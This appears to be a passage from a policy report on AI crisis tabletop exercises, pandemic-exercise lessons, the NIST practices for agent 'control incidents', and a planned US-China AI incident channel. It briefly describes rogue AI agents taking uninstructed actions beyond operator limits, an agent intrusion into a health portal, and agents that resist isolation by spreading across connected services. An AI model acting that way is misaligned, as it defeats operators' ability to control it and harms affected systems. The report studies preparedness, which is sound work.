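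Purchases are an easy follow-up when the host controls the money and the guests sell the products. This also calls for caution, because the 14 technology executives were unlikely to advise the Army to buy less technology. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, noted 19 points during the session and said none was a product. He thought the most important was that the Army has to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act without human approval. His staff began work on a "risk continuum", which might allow such agents more freedom in war than in peacetime, but settling that policy will probably take much longer than buying a tool.

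Neither exercise was mainly about rapid AI progress. CISA's exercise covered current threats and how to report them. The Army's scenario assumed much faster attacks, but the Army was looking for tools that companies already sold. An earlier Army exercise, with about 15 chief executives in September 2025, launched Project ARIA. Two of the project's three lines of work concern budgeting and supply chains.

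### What happened after Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Two pandemic exercises show what can happen to findings that are harder to act on. In October 2016, the UK government held Exercise Cygnus, which began seven weeks into a fictional influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part over three days, almost all of them public-sector workers, from central and devolved government, the health service, local emergency forums and prisons. The official report concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons on subjects such as social care and managing excess deaths.

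According to evidence before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government had completed only eight of the 22 by June 2020, several months after Covid-19 arrived. Ministers had set up a board in 2017 to improve readiness for pandemic influenza, and it was responsible for much of the work. But from 2018, officials paused or slowed much of that work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The same small group of people handled both emergencies, and they gave priority to the EU exit, which had a scheduled date.

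The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, also blamed a system with too many overlapping bodies and too little leadership. Another criticism concerns the choice of scenario, because the government had prepared mainly for influenza. Completing all 22 lessons would have helped with care homes and deaths, but would not have given the country a plan for mass testing and contact tracing. Governments run the same risk with AI if they prepare only for the rogue agents in their exercises.

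One useful follow-up to Cygnus was an emergency bill that officials drafted for an influenza pandemic. The government adapted it into the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Drafting a bill costs little and the text stays usable for years, whereas extra care home capacity costs money every month. After an AI exercise, a government short of money might therefore start by drafting laws and orders.

The US Department of Health and Human Services led the Crimson Contagion exercise from January to August 2019. In its scenario, travellers bring an influenza virus from China, and it kills 586,000 Americans. The players came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many other organisations. They were unsure whether the health department or the emergency management agency, FEMA, was in charge. The after-action report also found that the health department lacked the money and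 clear authority to lead the response, and that the United States could not make enough protective equipment at home.

The report is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19. Lack of time is a large part of the explanation, since no government could have rebuilt a mask industry in the five months after the exercise ended. But the government could have settled who would lead the response. Instead, the White House moved leadership from the health department to FEMA in March 2020, during the emergency.

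The Inquiry recommends rules that would address part of this problem. Governments would publish a report within three months of a civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six months, listing what each body will do, with exceptions for national security. They would also hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. A public deadline lets journalists and legislators ask why nothing has happened. But a deadline would not have freed officials from Brexit planning, so each action plan should also specify which staff the government will keep on the task when the next emergency comes.

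### What players asked for and what exists

By late 2026, governments had at least partly put in place much of what players in AI exercises had asked for. The table compares the main requests with publicly known measures. Secret plans may fill some of the gaps.

| What players asked for | What exists by late 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A way to reach Beijing about rogue AI | A US–China agreement on an incident channel | A published threshold, staff and procedure |
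| A playbook for rogue AI agents | Ten voluntary US practices for developers | A plan for the President's advisers |
| Independent tests of AI models | AI institutes in several countries; early access to some models in the US by request; EU power to evaluate models | Tests within hours, and access to models that US companies use only internally |
| Incident reports from developers | A California law; a New York law from January 2027; voluntary federal reporting | A general federal duty in the US |
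| A standing arrangement with AI companies | CISA's playbook; the White House Accord | Any obligation to help in a crisis |
| A threshold for a national crisis | The EU's procedure for large cyber crises | A rule for AI-enabled attacks that the three cabinets could have used |
| A way to shut down selected machines | Emergency orders for aircraft, and separate rules for some other machines | One procedure for all the machines in such an attack |

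Apart from CISA's playbook, the accounts of these measures don't credit an exercise. ExecutiveGov traces the ten US practices to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups attended the workshop on 14 May 2026 (the article doesn't give the number of officials). They discussed how isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many connected services. The players in Robot Insurgency met the same problem, but the two groups may have reached it independently.

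Exercises may have a more direct influence in future. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans a permanent group on AI incidents, which could use tabletop exercises to decide where new guidance is most urgent. Organisers who want a government document to reflect their findings could offer them to that group.

The ten practices for developers are the closest thing to the playbook that players wanted for rogue agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include building ways to stop agents quickly, holding drills, and beginning or resuming risky work only when senior leaders accept the risk. They focus on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits its operator has set. If an attacker tricks the agent into the same actions, they count as instructed,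 and the event is not primarily a control incident.

This distinction makes sense for an engineer who has the logs. A cabinet could not use it as a trigger, because in the first turn of Robot Insurgency nobody knows whether a person gave the agents their orders. An official adapting the practices for a national plan would need a trigger based on what the agents are doing, and could ask later who instructed them.

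### The channel to Beijing

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" after President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese government confirmed the agreement the next day, using "AI" instead of "SI". The two countries also set up a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

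The idea predates RAND's exercises. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in California, where Xi and his foreign minister appeared to want an emergency line for AI. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Officials told the newspaper that shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the plan in 2026. Some of the former officials who played in Robot Insurgency may have known about the earlier talks. If so, their request for a back channel and the later agreement have a common origin.

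So far the channel is mostly an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would require a warning or what should happen afterwards. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders want a human involved in any major military operation. Neither the KJZZ article nor the AsiaOne article mentions progress on the channel.

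The missing threshold is the hardest part. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

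Triolo's trigger would require a call if an intrusion like the one at the Australian Medicare portal happened in China. Chan's probably would not, since the agent caused no visible harm. Frequent calls about small incidents would give the staff practice and show each side what an ordinary warning looks like. But every call also reveals something about a country's models and defences, so either government might stop calling. As a compromise, technical staff could exchange short notices about minor intrusions, and senior officials could speak only when an incident endangers lives. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would bring in the two leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

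A government also can't warn Beijing about an incident that its own companies have not reported. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, so a warning could reach Beijing weeks after the developer learned of the incident.

An exercise could test the channel between Washington and Beijing before a crisis. Two teams would play the two governments in separate rooms, with a single line between them and a delay set by the real reporting rules. In the scenario, an American company's AI agent would accidentally enter a Chinese power network, and the Beijing team would see the intrusion before any call came. The organisers would record whether that team treated the late warning as help or as a cover story, then repeat the session with the warning arriving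 before the team sees the intrusion.
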